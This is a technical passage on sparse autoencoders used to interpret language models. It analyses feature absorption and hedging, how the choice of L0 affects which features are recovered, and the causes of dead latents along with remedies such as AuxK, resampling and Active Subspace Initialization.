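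The Gemma results deserve more weight than those from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Gupte and colleagues note that SAEBench warns against relying on its absorption test for models with fewer than two billion parameters, which may not represent first letters clearly enough. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on the small model Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B. The effect of width remains at equal L0 on the models where the test is considered reliable.

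### Concepts other than first letters

First letters are an unusual concept because they are rarely useful to a model outside spelling and similar tasks, so Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family has a parent feature and 4 to 16 children that imply it, as "Monday" implies "weekday". They took examples from ordinary text, trained a probe to detect each family in GPT-2 small's activations, and kept the absorption thresholds used for letters.

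Absorption was at least as common as for letters. These are the results for SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120:

| Design | Letters, mean | Families, mean | Letters, full | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 21.4% | 29.6% |

The effect of width on concept families was no clearer than on letters. Between 12,288 and 49,152 latents, mean family absorption in the BatchTopK SAEs rose at all three L0 values, for example from 52% to 65% at an L0 of 120, but the standard deviation between training runs was as high as 11 percentage points. In the TopK SAEs, mean absorption fell by about five percentage points at an L0 of 60 and stayed nearly constant at 120 and 240.

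Mean family absorption increased with L0 in both designs and at every width, although sparser codes should favour absorption. But in the SAEs with 24,576 latents, full absorption fell slightly as L0 rose. The two measures probably differ because when more latents are active, more of them can supply part of the family's direction alongside the main latents. This raises the partial score without stopping any main latent from activating.

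The family scores may also include some ordinary splitting. An SAE could have separate latents for individual animals and no general "animal" latent. The sparse probe would still select a few of these as the main latents, and the test could then count the others as absorbing a general latent that never existed. For first letters, Chanin and colleagues found latents such as 6510, which fires on most words that start with S but not on certain ones. Showing absorption for "animal" would require a latent that fires on most animals and does not fire only on those with latents of their own.

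## Feature hedging in dictionaries that are too narrow

Keeping an SAE small can limit absorption, since a latent for "short" cannot take over the S direction if the dictionary has no room for it. But Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to solve absorption, and narrow SAEs have a problem of their own. *Feature Hedging* shows that when two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent also takes on part of the other. In a small SAE, the "starts with S" latent might contain some of the direction for "said", because "said" is a common S word.

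### One latent for a parent and its child

The simplest case has a single latent and two features, a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. As before, $p_{10}$ is the share of inputs with the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the share with both. Suppose the latent's encoder and decoder both point along $f_1 + r f_2$. With $r = 0$ the latent represents the parent correctly, and with $r = 1$ it represents the sum of the two features.

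The reconstruction is the projection of the input onto this direction. Its squared error is $r^2/(1+r^2)$ when the parent occurs alone and $(1-r)^2/(1+r^2)$ when both features occur, so the expected error is

$$E(r) = \frac{p_{10}\,r^2 + p_{11}\,(1-r)^2}{1+r^2}$$

For small *r* this is approximately $p_{11} - 2p_{11}r + p_{10}r^2$, so, as with partial absorption, a little mixing always pays unless the child never occurs. The minimum is at

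$$r = \frac{\sqrt{p_{10}^2 + 4p_{11}^2} - p_{10}}{2p_{11}}$$

which is always between 0 and 1. The table gives the expected error in the two settings that *Feature Hedging* uses to illustrate the loss curve.

| Direction of the latent | Parent alone 30%, both 10% | Parent alone 10%, both 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (correct) | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$ | **0.070** | 0.143 |
| $f_1 + 0.50 f_2$ | 0.080 | 0.080 |
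| $f_1 + 0.85 f_2$ | 0.127 | **0.046** |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| $f_2$ | 0.400 | 0.400 |

An L1 penalty barely changes this. At a weight of 0.1, it moves the best direction by less than 0.2 degrees in either setting. The child occurs only when the parent does, so the latent already fires on those inputs, and adding some of the child to its encoder does not make it fire more often.

Squaring the error is essential because a latent for the parent alone makes no error on most inputs and a large one when the child occurs, and squaring gives that large error more weight. An earlier post on *Feature Hedging* compared the squared error with its square root, the plain length of the error vector. The correct direction minimizes the plain length in the first setting but not in the second. The post therefore proposed "snap loss", which starts training with the squared error and later switches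 to the plain length. Snap loss recovered the true features in the simplest artificial tests, but failed when correlations were stronger or when the parent never occurred without one of its children. On Gemma 2 2B, it made no clear difference to any benchmark score.

### Correlation without a hierarchy

Hedging does not require a parent-child relationship between features. The researchers trained single-latent SAEs, with separate encoders and decoders, on two features whose relationship they varied. In every case, feature 1 occurred on 25% of inputs.

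| Relationship | Feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 occurs when feature 1 is absent | What the latent takes on | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | – |
| Hierarchical | 20% | Never | Some of feature 2 | None |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Some of feature 2 | Can remove the mixing |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of feature 2 | None |

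The decoder bias, a fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, helps explain the signs. When the features were independent, the bias included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, its average over all inputs. The presence of feature 1 gave no further information about feature 2, so including feature 2 in the latent would not have lowered the error. If feature 2 is more common when feature 1 is present, the latent can lower the error by adding some of feature 2, and if it is less common, by subtracting some.

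In the hierarchical case, the latent's overlap with feature 2 was about a quarter of its overlap with feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula above gives 0.24 for these frequencies.

A stronger penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated but not hierarchical. In that case, feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, and if the encoder includes it, the latent also fires on those inputs, which the penalty discourages. Mixing disappeared when the researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1. When the features are anti-correlated, the encoder contains a negative amount of feature 2, which never causes extra firing, so the penalty has no effect.

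Two latents recovered both features perfectly, whether the features were positively correlated or anti-correlated, even with a weak penalty. This is good evidence that the shortage of latents causes the mixing. But a language model has far more than two features, and most pairs are correlated to some degree. When the researchers trained five latents on 20 features, most of them randomly correlated, the latents found the five most common features but also mixed in small amounts of all the others. Anti-correlation may be especially widespread, because most topics exclude most other topics. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

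### How hedging differs from absorption

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared reconstruction error | Pressure to use few active latents |
| When it occurs | Only one of the two features has a latent | Both features have latents |
| Features affected | Any that are correlated | A parent and child, or nearly so |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Gains some of the child's direction | Gains a negative amount of the child's direction |
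| Decoder of the parent's latent | Gains some of the child's direction | Stays correct |
| Decoder of the child's latent | There is no such latent | Gains the parent's direction |
| As the SAE widens | Usually decreases | Usually increases |

Widening an SAE can replace hedging with absorption for the same pair of features. In the hierarchical case above, a single latent has an encoder and decoder direction of roughly $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$. With a second latent and complete absorption, the first latent's decoder returns to $f_1$, but its encoder becomes $f_1 - f_2$, so it stops firing when the child is present. Neither SAE has a latent that both detects the parent whenever it occurs and adds only the parent's direction. Matryoshka SAEs, which limit absorption by training nested dictionaries, also show hedging in their narrow inner levels.

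### Measuring hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a latent contains part of another feature. *Feature Hedging* instead tests what happens when a feature without a latent gets one. If an old latent contained part of that feature, it should lose that part, so its decoder direction should change along the direction of the new latent. The test uses the decoder because absorption would change the parent's encoder but leave its decoder alone.

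The researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. For each old latent, they took the difference $\delta_i$ between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. The hedging degree of an SAE with *L* original latents is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \text{part of } \delta_i \text{ within the span of the new latents}\rVert - \lVert \text{part of } \delta_i \text{ within the span of 64 random directions}\rVert\Big)$$

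The second term removes the overlap expected by chance, so a value above zero indicates hedging.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

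An earlier test in the post on *Feature Hedging* used much smaller dictionaries, starting with 64 latents on the same layer and adding 64 at a time up to 512. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay within the span of the new ones, compared with about 2% for random directions. The share for the new latents fell as the SAE widened.

In one example of this mixing, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to fire on HTML code that loads style sheets, the files that control a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets but also other files. The "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the style sheet concept before the new latent was added.

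The hedging degree probably exaggerates how fast hedging falls with width. The test adds 64 latents, which enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50% but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most latents in the wide SAE will be unrelated to any of the new ones, so the average change would be small even if each latent contained many pieces of missing features. The test also cannot separate hedging from ordinary splitting, since a broad latent may move away from a new, narrower one that takes over some of its cases. So the evidence that hedging exists in language model SAEs is stronger than the evidence on how much of it remains at ordinary widths.

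Artificial data with known features allows a more direct check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and a wide range of frequencies. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models are also thought to have fewer latents than the model has features. When they strengthened the correlations, variance explained rose in most SAE designs, while the latents became slightly worse at detecting their features. Hedging would produce this combination, since mixing correlated features improves reconstruction.

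The best SAE reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the same data. Hedging is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and overlap between features matter more than the correlations they added. The comparison also favours the probes because their detection thresholds were tuned for each feature, whereas any latent activation above zero counted as a detection.

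### Setting L0 too low has a similar effect

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* proved that mixing features then lowers the squared error in TopK SAEs. It also demonstrated the mixing in BatchTopK SAEs with as many latents as features.

In one experiment, five features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

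A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active latents. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a smaller case with 20 features, about five of them active at a time. At an L0 of 4, the error was 0.42 for the trained SAE and 0.53 for the correct dictionary. A wrong dictionary would therefore look better than the right one on the usual plots of reconstruction error against L0.

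Too high an L0 causes a different problem, because many dictionaries can then reconstruct the input almost perfectly and the training loss gives little reason to prefer the correct one. With an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature test, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) may describe a more extreme example, in which 200 SAEs were trained on artificial data with nested features. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, but none merged them either. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, about ten times too many latents were active, and the typical best match between a latent and a true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. The minimum of a loss function therefore doesn't reliably predict what training produces. However, the runs covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, and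 such dense codes suggest that the sparsity pressure in those settings was weak.

Starting training with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. In the 50-feature test, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

*Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that all contain some of the same feature are less orthogonal, and in the artificial tests this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, sparse probes also did best at an L0 of about 200. Most public SAEs with a known L0 have one below 100.

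This does not establish 200 as the true L0 for these models. Chanin and colleagues found that, in Gemma Scope SAEs, the performance of the best single latent for a first letter peaked at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. Some probes in *Sparse but Wrong* combine 16 latents, and these may still work well with a denser code. The same L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

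### Comparing widths when the best L0 changes

The best L0 also depends on width. *Sparse but Wrong* trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features were active at a time, and the narrow SAEs were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6 instead of at 11. Even then they hedged, because the other 25 features had no latents.

Using the same L0 for both widths therefore biases the comparison. At an L0 of 7.6, the narrow SAE has the right number of active latents but the full-width SAE has too few, so some of the mixing in the full-width SAE would come from the choice of L0. An L0 of 11 suits the full-width SAE but gives the narrow one too many.

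The same concern applies to the finding that absorption increases with width at equal L0. If a wider SAE needs a higher L0, holding L0 fixed makes its code too sparse, so the comparison may overstate the increase. Matching the SAEs on reconstruction error would make the wider one's code sparser still. Comparing each width at its own best L0 would be fairer, but Karvonen and colleagues report averages over the same L0 range at every width.

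## Dead latents, their causes and the methods that revive them

A wider dictionary can reduce hedging only if the added latents fire, and many never do. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly two-thirds of the 34 million latents were dead, which limited the SAE's ability to give rare concepts their own latents.

### Why a silent latent tends to stay silent

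Training changes a latent only through the gradient of the loss. Take an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent *i*, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $f_i$ its activation. On an input *x*, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \big(\lambda - 2\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,\mathbf{1}[f_i>0]\;x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

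The gradients for a latent's encoder and decoder directions are both zero when its activation $f_i$ is zero. If the latent is inactive on every input, training has no signal to improve either direction.

The first formula also shows how a latent dies. When the latent fires, a stronger activation lowers the loss only if its decoder direction overlaps enough with the remaining error, so that $d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$ is greater than λ/2. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with that error, so nearly every firing leads to an update that weakens the latent. After enough of these updates, it stops firing.

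A TopK SAE has no λ, but a latent outside the top *K* still gets an activation of zero and therefore no gradient. It can recover by chance, because whether it enters the top *K* also depends on the strength of the other latents, which keeps changing. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell when training used at least one of the two remedies they recommend. Without either remedy, up to 90% of the latents were dead.

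### Dead or only rare

A latent counts as dead if it has not fired over a chosen number of tokens, so the number of dead latents reported depends on that choice. Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a million samples of artificial data.

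If a latent fires independently on each token with probability *p*, the chance that it never fires in *N* tokens is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. The table shows how often a working latent would be misclassified as dead under each window.

| How often the latent fires | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 102 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | Almost never |
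| Once in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Once in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 36% |

Long stretches in which a latent doesn't activate are more likely in real text than this suggests, because a rare name tends to appear several times in one document and then not at all in thousands of others.

A window of 10 million tokens is rather short for the widest SAEs. The 34-million-latent SAE could be expected to have a latent for a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired that often would have a 43% chance of not firing during the window. Some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may therefore have represented very rare concepts, although a latent usually fires on more than one token per mention.

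Some latents fire occasionally but represent nothing, so a longer window cannot separate all the useful latents from the useless ones. Bricken and colleagues plotted how many latents fired at each frequency and often found two peaks. In one of their SAEs, the peaks were at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all latents near the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, but almost none near the lower-frequency peak were. They called the lower-frequency group the ultralow density cluster and concluded that it was an artefact of training. Longer training killed more of these latents, so a low count of dead latents early in training can be misleading.

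Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another small model, found that no latents were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder directions of these rare latents were nearly identical, while their decoder directions were not. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Latents for different rare concepts would not have such similar encoder directions or fire together like this.

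Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, explains the rare latents as ones that had no useful decoder direction and that training had suppressed in every available way. They put almost all their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a fixed bias from its input, which leaves a nearly constant value at each of those neurons, so weights of the opposite sign hold the latent's activation down on every input. The notes conclude that the L1 penalty kills latents before they acquire a useful direction.

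These findings suggest several ways to tell a failed latent from one that represents a rare concept. A failed latent has an encoder direction that many other latents share, and the texts on which it fires have nothing in common. Bricken and colleagues could also separate the two groups by combining each latent's firing frequency, its bias, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. Frequency alone was often enough in small experiments, but the two groups' frequencies overlapped in SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty.

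### How many latents are alive at each width

The three Claude SAEs used the same L1 weight, and each had a larger share of dead latents than the one before. The table also includes Gao and colleagues' two figures for TopK SAEs.

| Studied model | Remedies for dead latents | Width | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | As published | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | As published | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
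| Claude 3 Sonnet | As published | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-2 small | None | About 2 million | Up to 90% | As few as 0.2 million |
| GPT-4 | Transposed start and AuxK | About 16 million | 7% | About 15 million |

The largest of three SAEs trained on Claude was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. The increase in live latents was 54% of the increase in width from the smallest SAE to the middle one, and only 31% from the middle one to the largest.

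The last two rows do not show how much the remedies achieved, because the SAEs differ in width and in the model studied. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) attributes the 90% figure to the 16-million-latent SAE, but that figure comes from the test on GPT-2 small.

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) found the same trend outside language. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on a model that outlines tumours in brain scans. Larger dictionaries had more specific latents but a substantially higher share of dead ones, so they chose a factor of 16 as the best compromise.

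Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts of dead latents in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, some to reconstruct the residual stream and others to reconstruct the attention output, which is what one attention layer adds to that stream. The next table shows the share of latents that are dead in the middle layer, with the number of live latents in brackets. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the widths in the table are expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16.

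| Activations | L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 32 | 69% (5,100) | 80% (6,600) | 87% (8,400) |
| Attention output | 128 | 15% (13,900) | 26% (24,400) | 37% (41,200) |
| Residual stream | 32 | 27% (12,000) | 46% (17,800) | 61% (25,300) |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% (16,400) | 0.1% (32,700) | 0.4% (65,200) |

In the worst case, quadrupling the dictionary's width added 49,000 latents, but the number of live ones rose by only about 3,300. In the best case, nearly every added latent was alive. The width at which death becomes a problem therefore depends heavily on L0 and the activations, and it also depends on training details. In another set of runs by Wang and colleagues on the same attention output, 37% of 32,768 latents were dead at an L0 of 60, compared with 55% at an L0 of 64 in the runs that supplied the table, so the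 contrasts within the table are more informative than the exact percentages.

### What causes latents to die

**Low L0.** The average latent fires on a share L0/*M* of tokens, where *M* is the width. Halving L0 or doubling the width halves this share, so the average latent receives fewer gradients. In the middle-layer SAEs on attention outputs, the dead share fell from 69% to 55% and then to 37% as the width and L0 doubled together, even though the average share stayed constant. A latent has to be among the *K* strongest on some input to fire, which is easier when *K* is larger.

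**Activations that fill only part of the space.** Wang and colleagues used the effective rank to measure how evenly activations vary across dimensions. They divided each singular value of the activations, which measures variation along one of a set of orthogonal directions, by the sum of all the singular values, then applied the formula that Bereska and colleagues used to count effective features. The effective rank equals the full dimension when activations vary equally in all directions, and is lower when a few directions dominate. It was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs across several model families, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Among public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

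A random starting direction lies mostly outside the part of the space where such activations vary. The few latents that do point into that part then plausibly take up most of the places in the top *K*, leaving the rest with no gradient. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have established this mechanism.

Effective rank cannot fully explain dead latents. In one set of residual stream SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 but 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost the same (3,611 and 3,634).

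**Optimiser momentum.** Most SAEs train with the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Each update is the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Wang and colleagues argue that these averages become stale while a latent is silent and cause a damaging jump when it fires again. They say momentum accumulates during the silence, but under Adam's rule both averages shrink towards zero.

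The first gradient after a long silence still causes a large jump. With Adam's usual settings, a gradient *g* sets the running averages of the gradient and its square to 0.1*g* and 0.001*g*², so the update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. A steady gradient moves a parameter by one learning rate per step. Adam keeps moving the parameter in the same direction on later batches, even if the latent fires on none of them, and the total movement from the single batch comes to about 32 learning rates. If that batch happened to weaken the latent, the latent may not fire again.

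A latent gets no gradient from a batch in which it doesn't fire, and this affects rare latents most. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once in a million tokens gets a gradient on only about one batch in 244. Wider SAEs tend to have more of these rare latents, so they are more exposed to the problem.

Bricken and colleagues list other conditions under which more latents died: a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and very long training.

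### Resampling, ghost gradients and a gradual penalty

The first widely used remedy was to restart dead latents during training. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of a million steps:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely.
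4. Scale that input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder the same way, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's running averages for the changed parameters.

The procedure gives each dead latent a direction that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. The short encoder makes the latent fire only weakly at first and disturb the others less. Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents likely to be interpretable. It worked better than restarting the latents with random weights.

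Each round of resampling caused a sudden spike in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. All four rounds took place in the first tenth of training, so the procedure could not revive latents that died later.

Ghost gradients replaced these sudden restarts with a continuous signal. They add a loss term that trains dead latents to reproduce the error left by the live ones, so dead latents get a gradient even though they do not fire. In February 2024, Anthropic reported that the method was a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. A bug had also applied it to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers said they did not understand well when or why ghost gradients helped, and the following month they announced that their view had changed.

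For SAEs with an L1 penalty, a simpler remedy is to raise the penalty gradually from zero, so that latents can learn useful directions before it suppresses them. Gao and colleagues did this over the first 5% of training for their comparison SAEs on GPT-4, and used resampling for those on GPT-2 small. The comparison SAEs generally had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had no trouble with dead latents in L1 SAEs trained on artificial data once they introduced the penalty gradually.

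### Matching the encoder to the decoder

Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder can then diverge during training. This initialization requires no extra compute.

A simple case shows why it helps. Suppose a single latent fires with activation *a* on an input *x*, and ignore the biases. If its decoder direction *d* has length 1, firing changes the squared error by

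$$\lVert x - a\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert x\rVert^2 = a^2 - 2a\,(d\cdot x)$$

If a latent's encoder and decoder directions start out the same, $d\cdot x$ equals *a* and the error falls by *a*², so the latent is useful from its first firing. If the directions are random and unrelated, $d\cdot x$ is close to zero and the error rises by about *a*², so training begins by suppressing the latent.

In tests on GPT-2 small, initializing the encoder to the transpose of the decoder substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to this initialization combined with the AuxK loss.

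### AuxK

AuxK follows the same idea as ghost gradients, but on each input it trains only the most promising dead latents:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error *e* = *x* − $\hat{x}$ that the live latents leave.
3. Take the 512 dead latents that respond most strongly to the input, and use their activations to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error.
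4. Add the squared difference to the ordinary loss, with a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

A latent that comes to represent part of the missing information can then enter the top *K* and become live. The number 512 is a power of two near half the activation dimension, and the results were not very sensitive to it or to the weight of 1/32.

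AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, because the SAE has already calculated how strongly every latent responds to the input. At large scale, the AuxK loss term rarely produced invalid numbers, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero when it did to keep training from collapsing.

AuxK does nothing for a latent that fires just often enough not to count as dead under the 10-million-token rule. Ayonrinde found that the least frequent latents in public TopK SAEs fired less often than the trend among the other latents predicts. Such latents get few updates, so they become less useful and fire even less often. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the trend predicts. An additional loss term applies the AuxK method to these latents before they die.

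### Starting where the activations vary

Wang and colleagues try to prevent latents from dying instead of reviving them. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, they use a sample of activations to find the 768 orthogonal directions with the most variation. They then project every random decoder direction onto the subspace that these directions span, and start the encoder as the decoder's transpose. The projection raises the average share of a decoder direction's squared length that lies in this subspace from 19% to 100%.

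The table compares SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50 on the middle layer's attention output. Results are averaged over three runs, and the error is one minus the fraction of variance explained.

| Method | Dead latents | Error | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

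The plain TopK SAEs were also initialized with their encoder and decoder as transposes of each other, yet about half of their latents died. This initialization alone is therefore not enough to prevent dead latents on activations like these.

To check that the choice of directions matters, Wang and colleagues also projected the starting directions onto random subspaces of the same size, which made all the results worse. This supports the claim that a mismatch between starting directions and activations kills latents, but it does not show how.

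As SAEs approached a million latents, Active Subspace Initialization left more of them dead than AuxK did. Wang and colleagues combined it with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's parameters and running averages only on batches where the latent has a gradient. This avoids the oversized jump after a period without gradients and the drift that follows it. At a million latents, 87% were dead in the plain TopK SAE and less than 1% with both changes. The combination also had the lowest reconstruction error at that width. The comparison shows what SparseAdam adds to Active Subspace Initialization, but not how well SparseAdam would work alone.

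In Llama 3.1 8B, the method brought little improvement on the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place, because activations there already vary in nearly every direction. It also failed when training began with a high L0 and lowered it later, because the directions drifted out of the chosen space during the dense, high-L0 phase. This conflicts with the evidence that starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. Wang and colleagues suggest running the dense phase on activations compressed to the chosen space, but they do not report testing this.

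The evidence so far suggests that the method does not cause the SAE to miss features outside the chosen space. Reconstruction error in the directions with the least variation was almost the same with the method (0.0033) as without it (0.0035), and hardly any live latents pointed in those directions in either case.

### Making every latent fire

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs reverse the TopK assignment by keeping, for each latent, the *m* inputs in the batch that activate it most strongly. Every latent therefore fires in every batch and gets a gradient.

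If *m* were the same for all latents, they would all fire equally often, even though features differ widely in frequency. Ayonrinde therefore sets *m* for the *i*-th most frequent latent in proportion to $1/(i+\beta)$, a form of Zipf's law, with β about 6.8 on GPT-2 small. Loss recovered was more than 10% lower with an equal *m* for all latents than with this Zipf distribution.

Training starts with the BatchTopK rule and two extra losses, AuxK and the term for dying latents. A final phase switches to the Feature Choice rule and drops both losses.

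Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs with about 6,000, 16 million and 34 million latents. The evidence for the two larger widths is thin, because the experiments the paper describes used GPT-2 small with expansion factors of 4 to 32, which give at most 24,576 latents. At about 6,000 latents, an ordinary TopK SAE also had no dead latents, so that comparison cannot show an advantage for Feature Choice.

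The guarantee is also hard to keep at large widths. With 34 million latents and 200 active per token, a batch needs 170,000 tokens to average one firing per latent, and Zipf quotas would require far more. The batches in these experiments had 1,536 tokens. Ayonrinde notes that batches must be large enough for every latent to fire at least every few batches.

Having no dead latents is also weaker evidence for the method when its rule forces latents to fire, because even a latent that matches no feature will fire on whichever inputs suit it best. At equal sparsity, these SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance than TopK SAEs did, which is better evidence.

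### Whether revived latents are useful

Having fewer dead latents is an improvement only if the additional live latents are useful. Wang and colleagues tested this by plotting reconstruction error against the number of live latents for SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. At equal numbers of live latents, SAEs with Active Subspace Initialization had the lowest error and those with AuxK had the highest, above even plain TopK SAEs. At the largest widths, Active Subspace Initialization alone left more latents dead than AuxK but still had a lower error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

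That conclusion is too strong for SAEs of ordinary width. A plain TopK SAE needs a much larger dictionary to end up with as many live latents as an AuxK SAE, so its live latents have survived from a larger pool of starting directions, which is an advantage unrelated to revival. A comparison at equal total width is more favourable to AuxK. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, AuxK reduced error two-thirds as much as Active Subspace Initialization did.

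Both methods left almost no latents dead in these runs, so they had nearly equal numbers of live latents at equal width, which allows a fairer comparison of latent quality. The error was about 1.7% lower with Active Subspace Initialization. The gap was the same size at an L0 of 70, where far fewer latents died in the first place. The latents in an AuxK SAE therefore seem somewhat less useful for reconstruction, but the difference at this width is small. It may be larger at a million latents, where AuxK has many more dead latents to revive.

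Reconstruction error does not measure whether revived latents are interpretable. Wang and colleagues rated 50 latents from a plain TopK SAE and 50 from one with Active Subspace Initialization, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. For 30 of the plain TopK latents and 31 of the others, the texts that activated the latent followed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. This suggests that Active Subspace Initialization adds latents without making them less interpretable. The ratings did not include an AuxK SAE, so they cannot show whether revived latents are as interpretable as the rest.

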